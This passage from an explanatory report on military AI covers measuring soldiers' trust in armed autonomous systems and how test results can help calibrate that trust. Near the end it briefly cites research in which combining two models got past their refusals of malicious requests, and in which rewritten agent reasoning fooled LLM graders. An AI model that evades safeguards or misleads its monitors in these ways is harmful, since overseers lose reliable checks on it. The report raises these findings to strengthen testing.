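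The live-fire event had the best design for studying calibration. Three groups had different levels of success with the drone, so researchers could have checked whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The quadruped also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it managed to align the weapon's sights and finish a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote new questions because existing scales had been validated mainly on civilians and on young service members with little field experience. With advice from soldiers at West Point, they asked respondents to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" (a close comrade) for actions in which people could die. These included staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision.

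They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. Using answers from three events that 67 soldiers had attended, they found four factors. One was about following the mission plan and working properly, one was about negligence or danger, and one was about how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions expressed trust but counted against the factor. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

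Their doubt is well founded, and the sample was small for this method. The comparison with a comrade also mixes different kinds of trust, since a soldier may choose the comrade because he is loyal or just because he shoots well.

Later publications from the laboratory add some findings but don't resolve the problem. The 2025 paper gives no trust scores from any event, and the team was still analysing its recordings. Slides from March 2025, Mezzacappa's *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (2025), list only the two factors about functioning and danger. According to Barth (2026), by May 2026 the laboratory was combining performance data, soldiers' opinions and physiological measurements. This is a reasonable response, since the questionnaire did not work well alone.

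The team also surveyed soldiers' opinions more broadly. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report four questionnaires, the largest with 140 respondents. The soldiers generally welcomed AI-enabled weapons as a way to increase a unit's power, but they did not see them as battle buddies or teammates. Opinions about lethal use ranged from never allowing it to fully accepting the AI's decisions. Many of the worries, such as weight, weather, batteries and breakdowns, were ones a soldier might have about any new equipment.

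In a smaller questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. Their average answers were between 70 and 80 per cent. In written answers to another questionnaire, some respondents demanded 100 per cent accuracy in recognising civilians and friendly troops. Confidence differs from accuracy, because an AI that reports 80 per cent confidence may be right much less often than that. A soldier with a firm threshold therefore still needs test results to know how often the AI is right when it reports that level of confidence.

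### Good gunnery and low trust at Fort Carson

The Army had seen soldiers' reluctance before. In 2020, at Fort Carson, Colorado, it tried out armed robotic vehicles that soldiers controlled from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores of four crews, each in seven live-fire engagements. Each engagement was marked out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify, and the crews qualified in 23 of the 28. Two crews scored more than 680 out of 700 in total. The least experienced crew was slow to find and hit its targets and scored 299.

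Their trust was much lower than their scores. The operators rated the robotic vehicle 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.86 for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The gunners rated it 3.50 and 3.67. Both groups rated its autonomous capability lowest, at 1.43 and 2.00. They did many tasks by hand even after substantial training.

The soldiers may have been right not to trust the vehicle in autonomous mode, where it had technical faults and its speed was limited for safety. Because they did so much manually, the gunnery scores mainly measure how crews performed with remote controls, and are weak evidence that the soldiers trusted the autonomy too little.

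The gunners' low opinion of the autonomous driving is odd, because they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, one crew member's answers partly reflect another's experience, and several low scores from the same crew are not independent evidence.

Reluctance to use a machine may also have little to do with trust. In a field exercise that Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe for the Modern War Institute at West Point, 357 cadets could use or ignore a robot dog called Spot. A researcher steered it so that it seemed to obey spoken orders by itself. On a quick raid, some platoons never gave it an order, but many eventually sent it ahead to scout. On a slower attack through dense woods, cadets abandoned it because it was noisy, clumsy and slower than they were. Leaving a loud robot behind before a surprise attack is sound tactics, however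 reliable the robot is. Because a person was steering, the cadets who grew more confident in the robot during the raid were relying on human judgement as well as the machine.

### What officers and the public say they would trust

Researchers can survey soldiers about weapons that nobody has built. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) reports that among 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, a significant majority would not want to deploy alongside robots. We can't tell from a figure like this what would change their minds.

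Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran an experiment in October 2023 to test what affects officers' trust in AI-enhanced military systems. He gave each of nearly 100 senior officers nine descriptions of a hypothetical AI-enhanced weapon or sensor in a war with a powerful rival. The descriptions varied in nine attributes, covering how the system was used, with what results and under what oversight. The officers rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale. Because the attributes were combined at random, differences in the average ratings show the effect of each attribute.

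Lushenko reports for the Modern War Institute that officers trusted systems more when the use was non-lethal, a human supervised, and misidentifications were rare. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent precision from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. Trust also rose when the system spared civilians, protected friendly troops, and contributed to the mission, and when its use complied with international law. Legal compliance still raised trust when officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar systems.

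Lushenko defines trust as a belief that the system will perform as expected. The officers' ratings rose when a system complied with international law, although compliance is no reason to expect a machine to work better. They were evidently answering a wider question, perhaps whether they would approve of using the system. This is encouraging for Regan and Davidovic because it suggests that senior officers already care about more than predictability. It also means that a single rating of "trust" mixes attitudes that a tester would want to measure separately.

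The following month, nearly 500 officer cadets from universities across the United States did the same experiment. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Under the decision rule, they seem to have given less weight to a wrongful engagement relative to a missed target, so knowing the error rates better would not necessarily make the two groups agree. Neither sample was representative of the armed forces, and all the respondents judged hypothetical systems using error rates the researcher gave them.

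Among the public, trust in a machine's reliability and interpersonal trust can change separately. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied how much of the work the machine did without a human. Greater autonomy had little effect on trust in the system's reliability, but it reduced interpersonal trust and the blame people put on the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

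Roff and Danks's slogan that more autonomy means less trust therefore fits only one of the two kinds of public trust. The finding doesn't test their argument, which was about how much trust soldiers can justify, but it does give researchers a good reason to ask about specific kinds of trust rather than trust in general.

### Do any of these measures capture trust in a weapon's values?

TOAST has no question about values. In the earlier example of the drone with 40 wrong marks, an operator who knows only the 96 per cent hit rate would give the same answers whether the 40 were wrecks or ambulances. A soldier who has laid an anti-personnel mine could give the mine the top score, since he understands it and it rarely surprises him. The closest item is the statement that a system performs "the way it should", but most people would probably take that to mean "as designed".

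The checklist that Ranes and colleagues used includes items on whether the system has integrity and whether it is deceptive, but researchers usually add the answers into one total, or into separate totals for trust and distrust. A respondent's high opinion of the system's reliability can then offset a low opinion of its integrity, so the total doesn't show the low opinion.

The Army's questionnaire covers some ethically important behaviour, such as avoiding fire on friendly troops. But the actions that Mezzacappa and colleagues list mainly concern the soldier's own side. A weapon could do well on all of them and still endanger civilians, prisoners or enemy wounded.

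Lushenko varied accuracy and lawfulness separately, so his experiment can show that each influences trust, but his respondents gave only one answer. Zwald and colleagues measured two kinds of trust, but one of them, interpersonal trust, is not the same as confidence that a machine will conform to ethical values. A person may refuse on principle to place interpersonal trust in any machine and still expect a particular weapon to spare ambulances.

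A 2021 proposal funded by the US Air Force, listed by Inknowvation, set out to develop a method for calibrating operators' trust in both the ethical behaviour and the technical capability of lethal robots. The proposal shows that someone in the field recognised the need to calibrate both kinds of trust, but it gives no evidence that the method works.

### Can they show whether trust is calibrated?

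Taylor's slides give a definition that makes clear what a study of calibration has to measure. It uses three probabilities of success: P(auto) for the system, P(man) for the person doing the task by hand, and P(trust) for the person's own estimate of P(auto). The definition, which comes from work by Okamura and Yamada, is:

- over-trust: P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)
- under-trust: P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)

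Suppose the target recogniser is right 60 per cent of the time in towns, and an operator is right 85 per cent of the time there. If he believes the recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time, he over-trusts it. If he believes it is right 80 per cent of the time, he is still badly wrong, but the definition does not count this as over-trust because he would rightly go on doing the job himself. The definition also ignores that some errors are more serious than others, but it gives testers three numbers on the same scale: the recogniser's accuracy, the operator's accuracy, and the operator's estimate of the recogniser's accuracy.

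The experiments with automated aids usually controlled how well the system performed, but measured trust on a scale that couldn't be compared directly with that performance. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. The average was 3.82 in missions where the system's advice was good throughout or at first, and 2.37 where it was bad throughout or at first. Trust moved in the right direction, but the ratings don't show whether 3.82 was too high, because no rating corresponds to a particular level of accuracy, such as being right eight times out of ten.

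Even without common units, the experiment showed one likely failure of calibration. When the quality of the advice changed partway through a mission, participants' ratings did not change significantly, although they received reports on whether their decisions had been correct. First impressions seem to have lasted for the whole mission. This would be dangerous for an operator whose drone works well only until dusk. However, with only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest adjustment.

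A recent study of West Point cadets and members of the public from several countries came closer to measuring calibration. Participants first identified a target on their own, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Because the study recorded their initial answers, researchers can tell when advice corrected a mistake and when it caused one. They can also calculate the two reliance rates. The cadets were less prone than the public to follow the algorithm blindly or reject it unreasonably. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that training could therefore reduce excessive reliance on AI, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military at present.

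The cadets were using decision support in a survey, while the soldiers who handled real armed robots mostly answered questions about trust in general. Researchers could combine the two approaches fairly easily. Before an exercise, they could ask operators to estimate how many of the next 100 objects the weapon will identify correctly, and how many ambulances it will mark as targets out of those it passes. Testers could then compare both estimates with what the weapon does.

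## How can testing help commanders and operators calibrate their trust?

A commander who believes a drone will wrongly mark one ambulance in a hundred needs a measured error rate to check that belief against. Testers can supply one, but its usefulness depends on what they tested, where, and how many times. IDA, the research institute where Tate works, argues that the use of some AI-enabled and autonomous systems is now limited by people's ability to understand and describe how trustworthy the systems are, not by the trustworthiness itself.

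### Choosing what to test and where

Testers can examine the drone's recogniser alone, the whole drone, or the drone with its crew. Which to test depends on who will use the result. An engineer comparing two versions of the recogniser needs scores for the recogniser. A commander deciding whether to send the drone over a valley needs to know how often the drone and its crew together strike the wrong thing. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a report on a session at a summit on military AI in Seoul, observes that many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people do. Testers also often leave out cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

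Testers then need to set the operating envelope. Crews can follow its limits more easily if they can check them before launch, as they can with the light level, the wind, the drone's height and a list of the vehicle types testers showed the recogniser. "Farmland in daylight" is too vague, because two crews may disagree about when daylight ends. To find the limit for light, testers can fly the same route over the same vehicles as evening falls, note the light level at which performance starts to drop, and set the limit somewhat brighter.

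The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes automated searches for such boundaries among its methods. It also includes runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system while it operates and switches it to a safe mode if it goes outside set limits. On the drone, this software could use a light sensor to stop target marking when the light falls below the tested level. The commander would no longer have to judge whether dusk was too dark. But the sensor can't protect against a factor nobody thought to measure, such as the colour of the soil.

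The less developers write down, the more testers have to discover for themselves. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, proposes checklists that the lead tester completes with the programme's manager before settling the test strategy. Testers run the hardware up to the limits the developers have defined, or until it fails if there are none. If there is no written procedure for replacing the model with a retrained one, testers ask for a demonstration during live testing.

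The result, which Pomales and Charnetzki call a trustworthiness metric, measures how carefully people built the system. A commander can't use it to work out how often the drone will be wrong. It is more useful as a list of gaps for the tests to fill. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate it in pilot projects.

Testers have to choose which conditions within the envelope to try. Developers who choose the conditions themselves may pick the situations they had in mind when they collected the training data, so an outside catalogue helps. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, collects realistic situations in which armed forces could use such weapons for targeting. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommends that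 tests include edge cases and harsh, uncertain environments.

Testers should draw trials at random from the conditions the unit expects to meet if they want to estimate a failure rate, and concentrate on the hardest cases if they want to find failures. Pooling results from the two kinds of testing gives a failure rate that doesn't describe any actual mission.

### The four types of test

The Joint AI Center's four types of test include more of the real setting at each stage. The center's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, also divides its test guidance into four areas, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

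Algorithm testing runs the recogniser alone on labelled images that developers did not use in training. A computer can process many thousands of images overnight and count how often the recogniser gave each label to each kind of object. Commanders can use these counts to reject a weapon, such as a drone whose recogniser confuses ambulances with troop carriers even in clear pictures. Operators can use them to learn the recogniser's typical mistakes, such as labelling covered hay bales as trucks. But the Department of Defense's guide warns that a small change in the input can change a model's output, so success on one image doesn't guarantee success on a very similar one.

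In human-machine testing, operators use the recogniser through its real display while testers keep track of the right answers. Testers can then calculate the two reliance rates for each condition. They can also use these tests to judge features that designers add to build trust. IDA holds that explanations of a machine's behaviour are useful when they improve appropriate reliance or stakeholders' confidence in claims about the system. If operators who see highlighted image regions accept more wrong marks than operators who don't, the designers should remove the highlighting, even if operators like it.

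Systems integration testing runs the recogniser on the drone's own computer, with the drone's camera and radio link. New errors can appear at this stage even when each part works on its own. If the video reaches the operator half a second late, the box meant for the tank may appear around the car behind it. The commander learns whether the recogniser still performs as well as it did in the laboratory, and the operator learns what a failing link looks like on the screen.

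Finally, in operational testing, ordinary crews fly realistic missions against people playing the enemy. These results are the most relevant to the decision a commander has to make, but also the scarcest, because a recogniser can process 100,000 images in the time a crew needs to prepare one mission.

The armed forces have had trouble fitting learned models into this sequence. In the Air Force's traditional process, an aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes into service. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, concludes that this clear division does not work for AI, which needs repeated evaluation and retraining as conditions change. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI at the time, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically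 trained to do this [type of] T&E."

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the drone has a fixed probability p of marking an ambulance as a target, and that the outcome of one sighting doesn't affect the next. The chance that it makes no such mistake in n sightings is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could plausibly be after a clean test, testers set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

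p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. A drone with a failure rate at or above the bound would produce such a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that the drone has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below the bound.

The imagined drone passed 50 ambulances and marked none. The upper bound on its error rate is 5.8 per cent, so the test cannot rule out that it would mark about one ambulance in 17. Testers need 299 sightings without a mistake to show a rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. To show the 1 per cent level separately in each of twenty conditions, they need 5,980 sightings (20 × 299).

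Even 5,980 clean sightings give less assurance about all twenty conditions together than about any one of them. If the drone's true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent in every condition, it has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean run in any given condition, but a 64 per cent chance of a clean run in at least one. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence in all twenty results together need about 597 clean sightings per condition, or 11,940 in total.

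Good weapons can also fail such a test by bad luck. A drone that marks one ambulance in 200 makes half as many mistakes as the 1 per cent standard allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 sightings without one. Testers can allow for one mistake if they plan for 473 sightings from the start. They shouldn't add sightings only after seeing a mistake, because a test that continues until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad weapons.

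A commander also has to turn the rate into expected harm. If the drone marks 1 per cent of ambulances and passes 40 of them during an operation, it has a 33 per cent chance of marking at least one. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how reliably the crew catches the mistake.

Armed forces will rarely be able to afford thousands of live sightings. Testers can manage with fewer if they also use other evidence, such as the record of an earlier version. The commander then has to rely on the testers' judgement that the older evidence still applies, so the test report should state that judgement.

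### What a useful report looks like

A report that helps a commander calibrate trust gives results by condition and includes the number of trials. For the imagined drone, after more testing, it might look like this:

| Condition | Ambulances shown | Marked as targets | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland at midday | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Farmland an hour before sunset | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Edge of a town at midday | 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
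| Town at dusk | 0 | – | No evidence |

Pooling the results gives 3 mistakes in 420 sightings, or 0.7 per cent, which hides the drone's problem with towns. The table shows the commander that one of the drone's two perfect scores is stronger evidence than the other, and that nobody knows how the drone behaves in a town at dusk.

An operator can't consult a table during an engagement, but he can remember that the drone sometimes marks ambulances near buildings. Pictures of the three mistakes may help him more than the percentage. Helmer and colleagues stress that testers must find ways to communicate results to the people who use these systems and decide whether to use them.

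### Why a clean record can mislead

Sightings are rarely independent. If the drone passes the same parked ambulance 300 times in an afternoon, the testers have learned very little about other ambulances. Statisticians have a standard approximation for trials that come in groups. With n trials in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of trials is

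n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 300 sightings over farmland came from ten flights with 30 sightings each, and the correlation between outcomes within a flight was 0.3. The effective number of trials is then about 31, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 9 per cent. If the light each day determined every outcome on that day's flight, the 300 sightings would count as only ten trials, and the bound would be 26 per cent.

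Testers who have seen no failures can't tell from the results whether failures are correlated, meaning that they come in clusters. They have to judge this from how they ran the test. The best precaution is to use many different vehicles, days and places, with few sightings of each.

Simulation can supply many more trials than field testing. A million simulated sightings without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at about three in a million, but only for the simulated world. If the programmers gave every simulated ambulance pale paint, a recogniser that depends on pale paint would pass every time. CNAS therefore recommends that test plans specify when and how far testers will use simulation, and how they will validate it. Testers could, for example, pick simulated scenarios at random, stage them in the field and compare the results. A few dozen comparisons will reveal a large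 discrepancy, but probably not one that affects one flight in a thousand. Simulation is more reliable for finding failures, because testers can check each one with a real flight.

The formula assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in war as in the test, but an enemy who adapts can change that mix. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a thousand hides a tank from the drone's recogniser. Testers who try 299 patterns at random have a 74 per cent chance of not finding that one, in which case they would correctly report that fewer than 1 per cent of random patterns defeat the drone. But an enemy who discovers the pattern will paint every tank with it, and the drone will miss nearly all of them.

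The Department of Defense's guide to autonomous systems lists adversarial testing, in which a team deliberately looks for ways to defeat the system. This is a more efficient way to find weaknesses an enemy could exploit than running more random trials. The failure rate in such a test doesn't apply to ordinary missions, so the more useful result is how much time, skill and access the team needed. If two people with a captured drone took a week to find a pattern that defeats it, a commander should expect the enemy to find one too, and should treat the drone's good record as temporary.

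### Testing people and machine together

The shortage of trials is worst when tests involve people. Helmer and colleagues note that testing AI usually takes a massive number of trials, while tests of most systems can include tens of human participants at best. Each participant can complete only a small number of cases.

They give the example of a system with 95 per cent reliable AI whose errors people struggle to correct. In practice, it may be considerably less reliable than a system with 90 per cent reliable AI that people work with more effectively. Suppose a crew makes 100 decisions with each system. In the first, the AI makes 5 mistakes, of which the crew catches 1, and the crew also overrules 2 correct answers, leaving 6 decisions wrong. In the second, the AI makes 10 mistakes, of which the crew catches 7, and the crew overrules 1 correct answer, leaving 4 wrong. Evaluators who tested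 only the algorithms would have chosen the first system, even though it leads to more wrong decisions in use.

Measuring the crew's contribution precisely is difficult. Suppose testers show each of twenty operators one ambulance that the drone has wrongly marked as a target, and all twenty stop the strike. By the same formula, as many as 14 per cent of similar operators might still let the strike go ahead. Showing each operator ten more marked ambulances would add less evidence than it seems to, because after the first one the operators know what the test is about.

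Testers also face a trade-off in choosing how many mistakes to plant. If a recogniser is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, an operator who sees 40 objects will meet only about two mistakes, which is too few to measure how well he catches them. Raising the share to 30 per cent gives testers more data, but it also gives the operator good reason to be suspicious, so he may perform much better than he would after a quiet month with a reliable drone. A reasonable compromise is to plant a few mistakes late in a long and otherwise realistic session, and accept a rough estimate.

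Helmer and colleagues report that there is no validated way to model people and machines working together, so simulated operators cannot yet replace real ones in testing. The Department of Defense's guide to autonomous systems also acknowledges that models and measures of such teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. Helmer and colleagues also want people involved earlier, since testers traditionally bring them in late in development, when a badly designed display is hard to change.

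A guidebook from the Pentagon's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) covers lethal autonomous weapons that use learned models. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote the guidebook, which was released in April 2025, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). Its recommendations cover development and all of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and emphasize the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. Companion guides cover designing systems for human-machine teams and planning tests of how people and AI work together.

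The center, as quoted in *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), defines calibrated trust as a process in which people strive towards placing "an appropriate amount of trust" in a machine, given what it does well and badly. This definition suits weapons that change, because it implies that calibration is never finished. But testers can't turn "appropriate" into a pass mark until someone decides how bad each kind of error is.

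The guidebook draws on emerging practices and measures, and a recommendation to measure trust is hard to carry out. The center asked Mezzacappa and colleagues' laboratory to develop standards for measuring trust. They have tried their methods on soldiers, but difficulties with their questionnaire show that much work remains.

### Retesting after an update

Davidovic and Regan call for testing that is "cradle to grave" and modular. In modular retesting, testers repeat the tests of the changed part and whatever depends on it, and keep the earlier results for the rest. If an update teaches the drone's recogniser a new enemy vehicle, the testers don't need to retest the airframe.

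Testers can begin by running the old and new recognisers on the same stored images and listing every image on which the two disagree. If the versions differ on 80 images out of 50,000, one person can look at all 80 in an afternoon. Those 80 might include four ambulances that the new version marks and the old one did not, a change far too small to show in the average score. The National Academies also want testers to evaluate a retrained model under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones.

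Stored test images become less useful the more they are reused. Developers who see which ones the recogniser gets wrong will fix those mistakes, and the test score will rise faster than performance in the field. Testers can slow this by keeping some images secret from the developers and regularly adding new ones.

Working out what depends on the changed part is harder. Suppose the new recogniser is just as accurate as the old one but reports higher confidence for every object. The drone's unchanged software still marks anything above the old threshold, so it now marks more vehicles, including more ambulances. The crew also depends on the recogniser. They learned their habits on the old version, so they may keep checking for the mistakes it used to make and miss the new ones.

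Systems with several models can fail in ways that testing each model separately would not reveal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, cite an experiment in which two apparently safe models each complied with under 3 per cent of malicious requests. An attacker who used them in combination succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately and neither model was part of a weapon, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in military software. But the experiment does show that testing models separately can't replace testing the whole system. After an update, testers should always repeat at least a small set of complete missions.

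### Shadow testing and monitoring in service

In shadow testing, the system receives live data and makes decisions, but nothing acts on them. The drone's new recogniser could run on operational flights for a month, recording what it would have marked, while crews see only the old version's output. This tests it on the real terrain and against the real enemy without putting anyone at risk from its mistakes. Similarly, according to the National Academies, some autonomous vehicle systems selectively record cases in which the AI and the driver disagree, which reduces the amount of data people have to sort through.

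Disagreements between an operator and the recogniser are an imperfect guide to the recogniser's mistakes. An operator who is right 85 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the recogniser's, will disagree with about 85 per cent of its mistakes. The rest go unnoticed because both are wrong in the same way. That share is larger when the same problem, such as a blurred image, misleads them both. Someone also has to find out who was right in each disagreement, and in a war there may be no way to go back and check.

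Shadow testing also leaves out the effects of the weapon's decisions. An operator who never sees the new recogniser's marks can't be misled by them, so the month of flights provides no evidence about how operators would rely on it. A real strike would also change the scene, as other vehicles scatter and people run to help the wounded, so what the recogniser records after the point when it would have fired is not what it would have seen after a real strike.

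Monitoring continues after the weapon goes into service. The National Academies are certain that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. They want weapons to record what their sensors detected and what the model did, so that engineers can detect a change in behaviour and retrain the model. Commercial tools for this are often built for a constant, fast data connection, which units near the front are unlikely to have. Some of those units may therefore need equipment and trained people to retrain and retest models themselves. Helmer and colleagues also expect that testing will have to be repeated when the environment or the use changes, perhaps rapidly and in the theatre of war.

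Monitoring detects common errors well but is slow to detect rare ones. Suppose a change of season raises the share of ambulances that the drone marks from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and a unit passes two ambulances a week. On average, ten weeks will pass before the drone marks one. If the crew doesn't recognise it as an ambulance, the mistake may never enter the record. Pooling data from many units shortens the wait, provided they run the same version in similar conditions.

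Engineers can get earlier warnings by monitoring the model's inputs for changes, such as a shift in the brightness or colour of the images. A shift shows that the drone has entered unfamiliar conditions, but not whether it performs worse there. The warning is still useful because it lets operators know when the test results may no longer apply.

### When the system plans its own steps

These methods work best when a system behaves similarly each time it is in the same situation. Agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools, behaves much less consistently. Militaries are also starting to bring it into headquarters. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

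Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight, including the assumption that repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. An agent's output at each step becomes the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a very different plan. Two staffs who give the same planning system the same problem may receive different options, though neither has made a mistake. Testers who count twenty steps in one run as twenty independent trials will also be too confident in the result.

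One suggested method is to run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory to measure how much the system's results normally vary. Testers can then treat a later change as meaningful only if it exceeds that variation. For a commander, how much the system's plans vary may matter as much as their average quality.

Test results can also stop being valid without a software change if the system has memory. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that tracks the ships around a naval task group. It passes its own inferences from one watch to the next, mixed in with the observations. The officer who takes over can't tell which is which, and the system gradually becomes different from the one testers examined. Since nobody has installed an update, nothing triggers a retest.

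One proposal is to keep a "frozen twin", a copy of the system exactly as the testers certified it. Engineers regularly give the twin a sample of the live system's inputs and compare what the two do. The comparison can show that accumulated memory has changed the live system's behaviour, but a person still has to judge whether the change is for the worse, since the system may have learned something true about the enemy. A fixed twin avoids a weakness of monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, which can miss a slow decline because the baseline shifts with it.

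Agentic systems also make it harder to choose representative cases. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system proposes two moves. A maintenance unit would go to a different support area, and a unit protecting the main attack would leave an hour before the attack begins. Testers who class both proposals as "unit reassignments" might sample only the harmless one. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the whole sequence of steps, including what the system had authority to do. Language models can help grade these sequences, but they need testing too, because in one study Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

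They mainly recommend dropping broad claims that a system is reliable and supporting narrower ones: that it is fit for a particular role in a stated context, that software checks certain high-consequence actions against written rules before they happen, and that variation between runs stays within a measured range. This applies the operating envelope to planning software. The idea comes partly from self-driving cars, whose makers can give fairly stable descriptions of weather, road types and speeds in advance. A headquarters at war is harder to describe, and a commander's intent is harder to turn into a rule than a speed limit is.

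Richard and colleagues did no empirical testing, and many of the methods they discuss have not been validated in command and control. But their point about repeatability is well supported. Experiments have found that a language model's output can vary substantially between identical runs, even with settings that users expect to prevent this. The proposed remedies are less certain, so an armed force should try them in exercises before adopting them.

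They leave open how to show that people can supervise such a system, partly because nobody can judge whether reliance is calibrated without a measured baseline of performance. Approval rates can't show this, because an officer who approves 98 per cent of recommendations may have learned that the system is very good, or may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues advise recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. In an exercise, testers could also insert recommendations they know to be bad and count how many the officer approves.

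## How can testing show that a weapon acts in line with ethical values?

Testers can count how often a drone marks an ambulance, but only after someone has decided that doing so is a violation. To test ethical conduct more widely, people have to turn each value into behaviour that an observer can see and score.

### From a principle to a pass mark

Distinction, the rule that fighters may attack only lawful targets, is the easiest of the main rules of war to turn into a test. Enemy soldiers and tanks are lawful targets. Civilians are not, unless they are taking part in the fighting, and neither are medics, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. For the imagined drone that marks armoured vehicles, part of the rule might become a test like this:

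| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Attack only lawful targets |
| Rule for the mission | Mark only enemy armoured vehicles, and none whose crew is surrendering |
| Required behaviour | Remove the mark within two seconds of a clear sign of surrender |
| Scenario | A troop carrier stops and its crew climbs out with raised hands |
| Pass criterion | The mark stays on in fewer than 1 per cent of such scenes, and the drone still marks at least 90 per cent of carriers whose crews are fighting |

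Each step narrows the principle. The mission rule covers only vehicles, which makes the test manageable, but the test doesn't cover missions against people on foot. No treaty sets the two-second figure, so someone has to choose it, perhaps based on the time an operator takes to confirm a strike. Writing the scenarios takes the most imagination, because a crew may also surrender by hanging a shirt from a hatch, and raised hands may cover only four pixels of the drone's video.

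The pass criterion has two parts because a drone that never marked anything would pass the first without a mistake. The 1 per cent is the most risk that a commander will accept from the drone before the operator's own check. It does not permit attacks on one surrendering crew in a hundred. Showing that the drone stays within this limit takes about 300 different scenes without a mistake.

A list of questions can help testers find scenarios they would otherwise miss. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose that developers keep a database for each weapon. It would list every autonomous capability, its intended uses, its known risks, and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment. Their example is a weapon that recognises faces or postures. Testers would ask whether it can tell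 that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether it can assess the surroundings, and whether disguises fool it. They would also ask how each capability interacts with the others.

The approach covers decision-support software, which debates about "autonomous weapons" tend to overlook. But it is a proposal without trial results, and it does not set a threshold for failure. A team could answer every question conscientiously and still not know how many surrenders the weapon can miss before it should fail the test.

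### Why a classifier can be 98 per cent accurate and fail

Suppose a drone passes 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. Its classifier finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. On average:

- lawful targets flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- other objects flagged: 0.02 × 980 = 19.6
- share of flagged objects that are not lawful targets: 19.6 / 38.6 = 51 per cent
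- accuracy: (19 + 960.4) / 1,000 = 97.9 per cent

The classifier labels about 98 per cent of the objects correctly, yet roughly half of the objects it flags are not lawful targets. A classifier that flagged nothing would be slightly more accurate, at 98.0 per cent. Most of the score comes from the hundreds of cars and sheds that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

The choice of test images can hide the problem. On a set of 500 targets and 500 other objects, the same classifier would flag 475 targets and 10 other objects, so 98 per cent of its flags would be right. Developers like balanced sets because they give enough examples of each kind, but the 98 per cent figure would hold only on a battlefield where about half the objects are targets.

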